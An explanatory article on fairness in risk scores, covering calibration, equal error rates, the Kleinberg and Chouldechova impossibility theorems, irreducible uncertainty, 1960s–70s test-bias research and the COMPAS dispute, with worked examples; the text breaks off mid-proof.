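# Calibration and equal treatment in predictive algorithms when outcomes cannot be predicted perfectly

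## Scores, error rates and the uncertainty that no model removes

A risk score is a statistical model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that a person will have some outcome, such as a new arrest, a loan default or the onset of a disease. Courts, banks, hospitals and welfare offices use these scores to help decide whom to detain, refuse, treat or investigate. The outcome is often more common in some groups than in others, which has led to a long argument about what it means for a score to treat groups equally.

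Calibration requires that, in every group, a stated risk of, for example, 30 per cent comes true 30 per cent of the time. A second demand is that mistakes be equally frequent in every group. When the groups differ in how common the outcome is, and nobody can predict it perfectly, no score meets both demands. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved this for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, and Chouldechova (2017) proved a closely related result for yes-or-no decisions in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. The conflict therefore depends on how unpredictable outcomes remain even with the best model.

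### The true risk of a record

A model works from recorded data: age, past convictions, income, a blood test, whatever the file happens to contain. Write X for the record and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 if it occurs and Y = 0 if it does not. Many people can share a record and still turn out differently. The true risk for a record x is the share of people with that record for whom the outcome occurs:

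p(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x)

So a person's true risk depends only on what is in their record. Two defendants with the same age and the same convictions have the same true risk, even if one has just found a steady job that no file mentions. Kleinberg and colleagues build this into their model by treating people with the same record as indistinguishable to any procedure that works from it. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, use the same benchmark, the probability of the outcome given all the information available to the algorithm. Nobody observes this probability for a single person. Hoessly (2025) notes in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that a patient either has the event or does not, and the most anyone can check is an average over many similar patients.

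A risk score S is an estimate of p(x), and it can be a poor one. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, note that a tool may report only a rank from 1 to 10, loosely related to the true risk. But suppose that the score equals the true risk exactly. Kleinberg and colleagues make the same generous assumption, because any limit that holds when every true risk is known also holds when the risks have to be estimated. Any problem that remains under this assumption cannot be due to a careless model or a small dataset.

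### Two groups of a hundred people

Groups A and B each have 100 members. In group A, 50 members have a true risk of 0.8 and 50 have a true risk of 0.2. In group B, 20 members have a true risk of 0.8 and 80 have a true risk of 0.2.

An office turns scores into decisions by picking a threshold t and flagging everyone whose score is above it (S > t). With t = 0.5, it flags the people at 0.8 but not those at 0.2. The flag might lead to detention, a fraud investigation, or something welcome, such as a place on a treatment programme. The average outcomes are then as follows.

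| Group A | Outcome occurs | Outcome does not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score 0.8) | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not flagged (score 0.2) | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

| Group B | Outcome occurs | Outcome does not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score 0.8) | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not flagged (score 0.2) | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the outcome occurs, written P(Y = 1 | G = g), where G is the group. The base rate is 50 per cent in A and 32 per cent in B.

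One can read these tables in two directions, and most of the field's vocabulary comes from one reading or the other. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, presents the measures as conditional probabilities with the event and the condition swapped.

**Along the rows**, one starts from the score and asks about the outcome. Calibration within groups means that in each group, among people with score s, a share s have the outcome:

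P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and every group g

The example passes this test because 40 of 50 and 16 of 20 are both 80 per cent, and 10 of 50 and 16 of 80 are both 20 per cent. Chouldechova, like Corbett-Davies and Goel, uses a weaker test, which requires only that people with the same score have the outcome equally often in every group, even if that rate differs from the score. Corbett-Davies and Goel remark that a score of 1 − p(x), which ranks everybody backwards, passes the weaker test. It fails the stronger one, because in the example only 20 per cent of the people with a score of 0.8 would then have the outcome.

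Predictive parity applies the same idea to the flag. Among flagged people, the same share have the outcome in every group:

P(Y = 1 | S > t, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S > t, G = B)

The share is the positive predictive value, or precision, and it is 80 per cent in both groups. Calibration guarantees equal values when there are only two possible scores, but not when there are more, as Chouldechova points out. Suppose a score is perfectly calibrated, and one group's flagged members are split evenly between scores of 0.6 and 0.9, while the other group's are all at 0.6. The positive predictive value is then 75 per cent in the first group and 60 per cent in the second.

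**Down the columns**, the rates are calculated among people with the same outcome. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who receive a flag, P(S > t | Y = 0, G = g). Its denominator is everyone without the outcome, not everyone with a flag. The rate is 10 out of 50, or 20 per cent, in A and 4 out of 68, or 5.9 per cent, in B. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome who receive no flag, P(S ≤ t | Y = 1, G = g). This rate is 10 out of 50, or 20 per cent, in A and 16 out of 32, or 50 per cent, in B.

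Equal error rates means that both of these rates are the same in every group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave the condition its other common name, equalized odds, and defined it as independence: once the outcome is fixed, the decision tells one nothing further about the group. Balance is the version for scores. People with the same outcome should have the same average score in every group:

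E[S | Y = y, G = A] = E[S | Y = y, G = B], for y = 0 and for y = 1

The example does not meet this condition either. Among people who go on to have the outcome, the average score is 0.68 in group A and 0.50 in group B. Among those who do not, it is 0.32 in A and about 0.24 in B.

The office made 20 wrong decisions in each group of 100, but the kinds of mistake differed. Group A had ten false alarms and ten misses, while group B had four false alarms and sixteen misses. No one at the office favoured either group, and the rule does not use group membership. The difference arises because the two groups' scores are distributed differently. Most of B scored 0.2, so half of the people in B who have the outcome have that low score, and the rule misses all of them. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this problem infra-marginality. An error rate averages over people far from the threshold, so it depends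 on the group's risk distribution even when the same threshold applies to everyone.

### Which cases count as alike

The maxim "treat like cases alike" does not settle whether the office has been fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that both sides can invoke the maxim because they disagree about which cases are alike.

If people with the same score count as alike, equal treatment means that the same score leads to the same decision and carries the same information. A member of group A and a member of group B who both score 0.8 are both flagged, and each has an 80 per cent chance of the outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if 0.8 meant different things in the two groups, a decision-maker who knew this would have an incentive to treat the groups differently at the same score. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that a single threshold can follow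 from weighing the benefits and harms of the decision. If the benefit of preventing a crime is twice the harm of detaining someone, detention is worthwhile at a risk of 50 per cent or more, whatever the person's group.

If people instead count as alike when they have the same outcome, equal treatment means that they face the same chance of a mistake. Among people who will never be arrested again, a member of A has a 1 in 5 chance of being flagged, compared with 1 in 17 for a member of B. The member of A, as Kleinberg and colleagues say of such cases, has done nothing to warrant the higher score. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) describes the principle as horizontal equity, by which people who are alike in what the decision is about should fare alike. Hardt and colleagues also argue that equal error rates shift the burden of poor prediction from the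 disadvantaged group to the decision-maker, who then has an incentive to collect better data and is the one able to do so.

Which group has cause to complain depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. If they are detained, blameless members of A are detained more often than blameless members of B. If they are given treatment, sick members of B are worse off, because the rule misses half of them.

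Hébert-Johnson and colleagues object to the second reading with a weather example. A forecaster predicts ten winter days a year ahead, giving each day a 0.8 chance of rain in city A and a 0.2 chance in city B. It rains on eight of the days in A and two in B, so the forecasts were as good as anyone could ask. The mayor of A still complains that her city's sunny days were given a much higher chance of rain than B's sunny days. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reply that nobody could have told the sunny days from the rainy ones in advance. Likewise, no one can identify the people who will not reoffend at the time of the decision, so it is unreasonable to demand accuracy on that group.

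This is a good argument against inferring that a model is biased because its error rates are unequal. In both examples, the rates differ even though the predictions are as good as the information allows. The argument does not settle who should bear the harm caused by the forecaster's ignorance, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that equalizing error rates is a good idea in some contexts.

Scores can be calibrated even when they ignore information that distinguishes people within a group. If the office discards the information that separates people who score 0.8 from people who score 0.2, and gives everyone in A a score of 0.5 and everyone in B a score of 0.32, both groups are still perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 0.4, the office now flags everyone in A, including the 50 people whose records put them at 0.2, and no one in B. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare discarding information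 in this way to redlining, in which a bank judges applicants by their neighbourhood and ignores their own income and credit history.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration as a guard against it. The idea is to require approximate calibration within every one of a large collection of overlapping groups, where the records themselves pick out the groups. For every group C in the collection and every score v, the average true risk of the members of C with score v must lie within a small tolerance α of v:

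| E[p(X) | S = v, C] − v | ≤ α

The formal version makes a small allowance for scores that very few people have. The blanket score of 0.5 fails if the collection includes the low-risk half of A.

An office that already has a model can often pursue either goal by post-processing, or changing the model's scores or decisions without retraining it. Hardt and colleagues use post-processing to equalize error rates, basing new decisions only on the old score, the group and perhaps a random draw. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use it to make a score multicalibrated without reducing its accuracy.

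### The error of a perfect score

The usual measure of how accurate a risk score is overall is the Brier score, also called mean squared error. It is the average squared difference between score and outcome. For n people with scores s₁ to sₙ and outcomes y₁ to yₙ,

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower values are better, and a value of zero would mean that every person's score was exactly 0 or 1 and matched the outcome.

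Someone with a true risk of 0.8 and a score of 0.8 has the outcome with probability 0.8, and the squared difference between score and outcome is then 0.2² = 0.04. With probability 0.2 the outcome does not occur, and the squared difference is 0.8² = 0.64. The average is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. For someone at 0.2 the two terms swap places, so the average is also 0.16. Every person in the example contributes 0.16 on average, so the expected Brier score is 0.16 in both groups. Two groups can therefore have equally accurate scores but very different error rates.

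In general, a person with true risk p and score s has an expected squared error of

(s − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term measures the model's error and is zero when s = p. The second term, p(1 − p), does not depend on the score. Its average over a population, E[p(1 − p)], is the lowest possible Brier score. For a single record, it peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and is zero only when p is 0 or 1.

Hoessly ran simulations to show how large this floor can be. When true risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a perfect model had a median Brier score of 0.167. When they clustered towards the middle, a perfect model scored 0.2. In the evenly spread case, adding random errors of up to 0.2 in either direction to the predictions raised the median score only to 0.179, so almost all of the measured error still came from the uncertainty of the outcomes. A Brier score alone is therefore a poor measure of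 a model's quality, and comparing Brier scores between populations with different risks can mislead.

### Irreducible relative to what?

Irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty is the uncertainty about an outcome that remains even when one knows its true probability given the recorded data. Reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty is what more training data or a better model would remove. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by comparing not knowing whether a fair coin will land heads with not knowing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may put the odds at even in both cases, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

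For the Brier score the separation is exact. Write c(S) for the share of people with a given score who have the outcome. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give the identity

E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − c(S))²] + E[(c(S) − p(X))²] + E[p(X)(1 − p(X))]

The first term is miscalibration, the second is the loss from giving one score to people whose records show different risks, and the third is the irreducible loss. Recalibrating a score can reduce only the first. An earlier survey, *Classifier Calibration* (2021), combines the first two terms into a single epistemic loss and notes that the irreducible loss is zero only if every record contains enough information to determine the outcome.

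The blanket score of 0.5 for everyone in group A has a Brier score of 0.25. Miscalibration contributes nothing to this, lumping together high and low risks contributes 0.09, and the remaining 0.16 is irreducible. A better model would remove the 0.09, but only because the records distinguish the two halves of the group. If the office had never recorded the feature that separates them, the true risk given the record would be 0.5 for everyone in A, and the whole 0.25 would count as irreducible, even though the people would be the same. How much error is irreducible depends on the data recorded, so Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that reducible and irreducible uncertainty are not absolute notions.

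*JUCAL* (2026) states that useful new features lower irreducible uncertainty on average but can raise it for a particular case. Suppose an extra question splits the people with a predicted risk of 0.2 into one half with a true risk of 0.4 and another half with a true risk of 0. Irreducible uncertainty falls from 0.16 to 0 for the second half but rises to 0.24 for the first, since 0.4 is nearer to even odds. The average falls to 0.12. Reducible uncertainty may grow, however, because a model with more features to fit needs more people to learn from.

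Charpentier and Fernandes Machado further divide the error floor into a part that a fuller description of each person's situation would explain and a part that is chance even given that description. An office without that description cannot tell how much of its own 0.16 falls in each part. It is a hard empirical question how much of the error in real predictions is irreducible given the data in use.

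"Reducible" needs the same qualification, which the textbook definition omits. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two kinds of record. All the training data come from the first kind, where outcomes are fair coin flips. For the second kind, a hidden switch fixes the outcome completely. Uncertainty about the second kind is therefore pure ignorance, yet no amount of further data from the first kind reduces it, while a single observation of the second kind removes it. Similarly, a lender sees repayments only from the applicants it approved. If the applicants it turned down differ enough from its customers, another million approved loans may teach it nothing about them.

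## Admission tests in the 1960s and 1970s, and the COMPAS dispute of 2016

The conflict between calibration and equal error rates first came up in the United States, over the tests that colleges and employers used to choose among applicants. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed racial discrimination by universities that received federal money and by larger employers, and people soon asked whether the tests themselves discriminated. In 1969 the Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardized testing, while advocates of the tests feared that interviews would bring in more prejudice. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) recounts how researchers tried to settle the question with statistics between 1966 and 1976. Several definitions of fairness from that decade are mathematically the same as ones that computer scientists proposed forty years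 later.

### What the test researchers meant by fair

T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service gave the first formal definition of test bias in papers from 1966 and 1968. A college can predict grades from test scores by fitting a single straight line, called a regression line, to all its students' records. Cleary called a test biased for a group if the line's predictions for that group were consistently too high or too low. She compared scores on the SAT, a college entrance test, with grades at three state-supported colleges, identifying Black students from admissions records, a list from the civil rights organization NAACP, and class photographs. She found little sign of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to earn, which counts as bias under her definition.

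Cleary's definition belongs with calibration because it concerns how people with a given score perform. Hutchinson and Mitchell add that it matches the modern condition exactly only when scores and grades follow a joint normal distribution.

Critics objected that a test could pass Cleary's check and still lead colleges to reject capable applicants from one group far more often than from another. In 1971 Robert Thorndike proposed that a college should admit people from each group in proportion to the number of its applicants who would succeed. Nancy Cole proposed in 1973 that applicants who would succeed should have the same chance of admission whatever their group. This is one of the two conditions for equal error rates, and Hardt and colleagues reintroduced it in 2016 as equality of opportunity. Also in 1973, Robert Linn described the condition now known as predictive parity but did not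 recommend it.

Groups A and B are now applicants to a college, and the outcome is passing the course. Each applicant's score equals their true chance of passing, and the college admits everyone who scores 0.8.

| Proposal | What must be the same in both groups | Group A | Group B | Modern relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary (1968) | Pass rate at a given score, here 0.8 | 80% | 80% | Calibration |
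| Linn (1973) | Pass rate among admitted applicants | 80% | 80% | Predictive parity |
| Thorndike (1971) | Number admitted divided by number who would pass | 1.00 | 0.63 | None in common use |
| Cole (1973) | Share admitted among those who would pass | 80% | 50% | Equal false negative rates |

The college meets Cleary's and Linn's conditions but not Thorndike's or Cole's. To meet Thorndike's without changing anything for group A, it would have to admit 32 members of B. Only 20 of them scored 0.8, so it would have to admit 12 with a one-in-five chance of passing, while rejecting 50 members of A with the same low score. The pass rate among admitted members of B would drop to 57.5 per cent. To meet Cole's condition, the college would have to admit 48 of B's low scorers, and the pass rate would drop to about 38 per cent. It could also meet Cole's condition by rejecting about 19 of the 50 high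 scorers in A. Thorndike recognized the problem and wrote that fairness based on individual predictions and fairness based on group results "will always be in conflict".

### Why a weak test makes the conflict worse

Richard Darlington showed in 1971 how the size of the conflict depends on the quality of the test. He wrote each definition as a condition on correlations. Let r(G, Y) be the correlation between group membership and later performance, r(S, Y) the correlation between test score and performance, and r(G, S) the correlation between group membership and test score. A fair test, on each view, is one with the right value of r(G, S):

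| Idea of fairness | Required r(G, S) | If r(S, Y) = 0.5 | If r(S, Y) = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary: given the score, group says nothing more about performance | r(G, Y) / r(S, Y) | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Thorndike: groups differ as much on the test as in performance | r(G, Y) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Darlington's alternative: given performance, group says nothing more about the score | r(G, Y) × r(S, Y) | 0.10 | 0.18 |
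| No group difference in scores | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are based on an r(G, Y) of 0.2, the value Darlington used in his graph. Hutchinson and Mitchell believe that the translation into correlations is exact only for normally distributed variables, a restriction Darlington did not mention.

One row has a division and another a multiplication because the test is noisy. If the test predicts performance poorly, a large gap in scores predicts only a small gap in performance, so Cleary's condition requires the groups to differ more on the test than in performance. Darlington's alternative starts from performance and compares the scores of people who perform equally well. Much of the variation in scores is noise unrelated to group, so the gap in scores should be smaller than the gap in performance. This condition is the analogue of equal error rates, stated in correlations.

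Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions are incompatible unless r(S, Y) is 1, meaning that the test predicts perfectly, or r(G, Y) is 0, meaning that performance is unrelated to group. Multiplying or dividing by r(S, Y) makes no difference only in those two cases. Awkwardly, Cleary's definition also allows a test to be more strongly correlated with group membership the worse it predicts. If r(G, Y) is 0.2, a test whose correlation with performance is below 0.2 cannot meet the definition, since r(G, S) would have to exceed 1.

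Thorndike's condition falls midway between the other two (it is their geometric mean), but Darlington warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

### Petersen and Novick, and the end of the debate

In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to fair selection, with a long lead article by Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick. They were the first to consider requiring equal error rates across groups both for applicants who would succeed and for those who would fail. They also considered requiring equal success rates across groups among admitted applicants and equal failure rates among rejected ones. They recommended neither condition, arguing that each could hold only in unusual circumstances.

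Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that Petersen and Novick were wrong to think that equal error rates require the groups to have equal base rates. A college could admit 80 per cent of those who would pass and 20 per cent of those who would fail in both groups, whatever proportion of each group would pass. If those proportions differed, other measures, such as the pass rate of the people admitted, would differ between the groups.

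Novick and Petersen's wider conclusion did not depend on this step. They argued that formulas for parity between groups were unworkable and could sanction the discrimination that supporters of the formulas wanted to remove. They wrote that the real task was to find "some rational basis for providing compensatory treatment for the disadvantaged". In their view, a college should state how much it values each possible result, including a reduction in disadvantage, and then choose the admissions policy with the highest expected value.

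Research on formal definitions seems to have stopped almost at once after that issue. Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute this to the many competing definitions and the lack of an agreed reason to prefer one. By then, Thorndike and Linn had both said that the choice depended on values, which could not be derived from statistics. In 2001, Cole wrote that three decades of research had produced no clear procedure for avoiding unfairness, and that the profession and the public often disagreed about what fairness was. This explanation relies heavily on hindsight, but it comes from people who took part.

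Test makers turned to an easier problem, checking individual questions. Since 1979 they have looked for questions that equally able people from different groups answer correctly at different rates. Government took over the issue of how to treat whole groups. In 1981 the US Employment Service began, without public debate, to rank applicants only against others of their own ethnic group. Congress banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

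### COMPAS in Broward County

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an article published by the investigative newsroom ProPublica, revived the dispute. It was about COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool from Northpointe. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered a COMPAS questionnaire when they arrived at the jail. The software turned their answers into separate scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending, violence and missing a court date. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

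The article opened with two arrests for petty theft. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a juvenile record of misdemeanours, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, and received a risk score of 8. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had taken $86.35 worth of tools, and received a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was serving eight years for another theft. Any score based on probabilities will produce pairs like this, so the case for bias depended on the results across all defendants.

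ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters reached their results. They used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial. They matched names and birth dates to court records up to 1 April 2016. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75 per cent of the matches were wrong. The outcome they measured was a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets, some municipal violations and arrests for missing court. They then removed what they believed was everyone without two years of information, which left 7,214 defendants.

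The reporters also needed a threshold to calculate error rates. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. They treated a score of 5 or above as a flag because, according to Northpointe's own guide, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones.

COMPAS flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, a false positive rate of 45 per cent, and 349 of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest, a rate of 23 per cent. The false negative rate was higher for white defendants. Among those with a new arrest, 48 per cent of white defendants and 28 per cent of Black defendants had a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

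### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe answered with a 37-page report that judged the tool by how likely a medium or high score was to be wrong. On ProPublica's counts, 37 per cent of Black defendants and 41 per cent of white defendants with such scores had no new arrest, so the positive predictive values were 63 and 59 per cent. These values were close to predictive parity, and the small difference did not suggest that the tool exaggerated the risk of Black defendants. Northpointe called the gap in error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores. Groups A and B showed the same effect.

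In its reply, ProPublica accepted that more Black defendants should be expected to get high scores, but said that the results looked different from the defendant's point of view. The tool had flagged 59 per cent of Black defendants, when 51 per cent had a new arrest, and 35 per cent of white defendants, when 39 per cent had one. This is Thorndike's comparison from 1971, with ratios of about 1.14 and 0.88. The reply also mixes up the two readings of the table, describing the 45 per cent as a share of "higher risk defendants" when it is a share of the defendants with no new arrest.

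In September 2016 three criminal justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reanalysed the data for 5,278 Black and white defendants. They complained that ProPublica had ignored the accepted standards for detecting bias in educational and psychological tests. Those standards call for comparing the relation between score and outcome across groups, which is in substance Cleary's test of 1968. They found that a given score went with roughly the same chance of a new arrest in both groups, once they allowed for age and sex. By category, the figures were:

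| COMPAS category | White defendants with a new arrest | Black defendants with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

The tool also ranked Black and white defendants about equally well. Within each group, a randomly chosen defendant with a new arrest had about a 70 per cent chance of having a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant without one.

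None of this contradicts ProPublica's main finding. Flores and colleagues also calculated error rates, and found false positive rates of 42 per cent for Black defendants and 22 per cent for white defendants. They objected that reducing three categories to two misrepresents a tool that estimates probabilities, and that the threshold was only one of those available. But moving the threshold does not close the gap. When only scores of 8 and above were flagged, the false positive rates they found were 14 and 5 per cent, a larger ratio than before. Their stronger objection was that Northpointe had developed the reoffending scales for people on supervision after conviction, while Broward County was applying them to people awaiting trial. That is a reason to doubt the county's use of the tool under any definition of fairness.

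ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to receive a medium or high score, after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history, the seriousness of the charge and any later arrest. Its defenders could present this finding as independent of error rates. But adjusting for later arrest means comparing people with the same outcome, which relies on ProPublica's view that such people should count as alike. The same comparison would show a gap between groups A and B, even though their scores equal their true risks. Adjusting for age and criminal record removes some of this effect, but not the part due to other predictive answers in the questionnaire.

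ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* stated that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with a higher score. Its own table shows the reverse: 59 per cent of higher-scoring white defendants were arrested again, against 63 per cent of higher-scoring Black defendants. The mistake came from treating a higher likelihood ratio as a higher probability of reoffending. The likelihood ratio is the share of people with a new arrest who had a higher score, divided by the share of people without a new arrest who had one. It was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. To get the odds of a new arrest for people with a higher score, this ratio is multiplied by the group's starting odds, which were about 0.65 to 1 for white defendants and 1.06 to 1 for Black defendants. The results are odds of 1.45 and 1.70 to 1, or 59 and 63 per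 cent.

### Errors in the data

Researchers used ProPublica's files to test hundreds of ideas about fairness before anyone publicly identified an error in how the newsroom had built them. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found the error by plotting defendants according to the date of their COMPAS assessment. The court records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. ProPublica had correctly dropped such people if they had no new arrest, but had kept those who did. The file therefore wrongly included 998 people, all of whom had a new arrest. Northpointe, and Flores and colleagues, had both worked from the same data without noticing the error.

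Removing the 998 lowers the overall share of defendants with a new arrest from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. The effect on the disputed figures is uneven:

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
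| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

Correcting ProPublica's error cannot change the false positive rates, because they are calculated only from people with no new arrest, and none of those people were in the file by mistake. It barely changes the false negative rates, because the 998 had much the same scores as the other people with a new arrest. ProPublica's central finding therefore holds after the correction.

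Barenstein's corrected figures weaken other claims. The share of flagged defendants who were arrested again differs between the two groups by six percentage points rather than four, so predictive parity describes the tool less accurately. Slightly more than half of the flagged white defendants had no new arrest. The corrected figures also contradict ProPublica's statement that the tool underestimated white defendants' risk. They imply that the tool flagged about 32 per cent of white defendants, when 30 per cent had a new arrest, and about 57 per cent of Black defendants, when 43 per cent had one. At this threshold it flagged too many people in both groups, and the excess was much larger among Black defendants.

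The choice of outcome is a problem even in a cleaner sample. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue that a new arrest is a poor substitute for a new offence, because police practices differ from place to place and arrests may reflect racial bias. The same patterns affect the records of past arrests that risk tools use to make predictions. They also note that two years is the wrong period for a pretrial tool, because it includes arrests made long after the case has closed. The data also leave out how detained people would have behaved if released.

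Nobody has a record of undetected crime, so the effect of biased arrests on the gap remains unknown. Suppose that 100 of the white defendants with no new arrest had reoffended without being caught, and that their mix of scores matched that of the white defendants with a new arrest. With the corrected counts, the white false positive rate would then fall from 23.5 to about 21.5 per cent, slightly widening the gap with Black defendants. The share of flagged white defendants who reoffended would rise from 49 to about 56 per cent, just above the figure for Black defendants. On these assumptions, police who arrest Black offenders more readily than white offenders would undermine Northpointe's defence more than ProPublica's charge. With other assumptions about who escaped arrest, the error rates could move in the other direction.

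These weaknesses also affect the many later papers that use the Broward data as a standard test for new methods. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data used in fairness research, credits the COMPAS file with drawing attention to the subject but finds it limited as a general benchmark. It cites advice against using the file to demonstrate new methods, because results taken out of context could mislead the public debate about criminal justice.

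### Could a better score have satisfied both sides?

COMPAS was not very accurate. It ranked about 70 per cent of pairs correctly, only just reaching the level that Northpointe itself described as satisfactory. Darlington's formulas show that Cleary's condition and its rivals come closer together as a test improves, but agree only when the test is perfect. The formulas therefore only partly support the view, reasonable in 2016, that the dispute was about a mediocre product and that better questions or a better model would have given Black and white defendants equal error rates while keeping the meaning of each score the same.

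Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, describe the arguments over admission tests and COMPAS as one debate, unresolved after sixty years. Neither ProPublica's figures nor Northpointe's could show whether the conflict was specific to COMPAS or would arise with any score that predicts imperfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues and Chouldechova answered that question with their theorems.

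## The impossibility theorems of 2016 and 2017

The theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues, both proved essentially by counting people, show that the gap in error rates ProPublica found was not unique to COMPAS.

### Chouldechova's identity

Take a group of N people and write p for its base rate, which is the average of its members' true risks p(x). Then pN people have the outcome. The office flags all of them except a share FNR, the false negative rate, so the number of correct flags is

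TP = pN × (1 − FNR)

The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flags that are correct. For each correct flag there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones:

FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate, FPR, is the number of false flags divided by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome. Putting the pieces together gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The identity holds for any rule that makes at least one correct flag. For groups A and B with a threshold of 0.5, the numbers are:

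| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of the outcome, p/(1 − p) | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| False flags per correct flag, (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share of people with the outcome who are flagged, 1 − FNR | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Product: false positive rate | 20% | 5.9% |

Suppose the office missed only 20 per cent of the people with the outcome in B, as it does in A, and 80 per cent of its flags were still correct. The last two factors would then be the same for both groups, leaving only the odds different. B's false positive rate would be 9.4 per cent, still less than half of A's 20 per cent. To raise it to A's level, the office would have to let either the positive predictive value or the false negative rate differ between the groups.

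Moving the threshold does not close the gap in error rates, because the identity holds at every threshold. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) plots the error rates of a calibrated score for groups with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, and the gap never closes. Base rates in Broward County were also unequal, which guaranteed some gap at any threshold where COMPAS had predictive parity.

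The conflict can also be avoided when base rates differ if the office makes no false flags, because the middle factor is then zero and so is the false positive rate. Suppose half of the people with the outcome in each group have a record that makes it certain, and the office flags only them. Every flag is correct, and the office misses the other half in each group, whatever the base rates. Smola and Smola correctly state the exceptions besides equal base rates as a decision with no false positives or one with no true positives. Summaries, including *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, often name only a perfect classifier, which leaves out imperfect rules like this one. Neither exception matters much in practice, since an office can seldom be certain about anyone.

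Chouldechova also worked out how the gap in false positive rates affects penalties. Suppose flagged defendants receive sentences ten months longer than everyone else's. The expected sentences of two people who would not reoffend, one from each group, then differ by ten months times the gap in false positive rates. For groups A and B, the member of A would expect to serve 1.4 months longer because A has more high-risk records.

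### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg and colleagues consider the score itself, before anyone has chosen a threshold. They require calibration within groups, balance among people without the outcome, and balance among people with it. They prove that a score can meet all three requirements only if either the records allow perfect prediction, so that p(x) is 0 or 1 for every record, or the groups have equal base rates.

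The proof starts from calibration, which means that if n members of a group have the score s, then s × n of them have the outcome. The scores of those n members also add up to s × n. This holds for every score, so the sum of the group's scores equals the number of its members with the outcome. The average score in a calibrated group is therefore its base rate. In A, the scores add up to 50 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.2 = 50, and in B, they add up to 20 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.2 = 32.

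Next, split the average by outcome. Let u be the average score among people with the outcome and v the average among people without it. Then

p × u + (1 − p) × v = p

which rearranges to

v = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − u)

In A, u is 0.68 and v is 0.32. In B, u is 0.50 and v is about 0.24. Both pairs fit the equation.

Balance now requires u and v to be the same in both groups. Setting the two expressions for v equal gives

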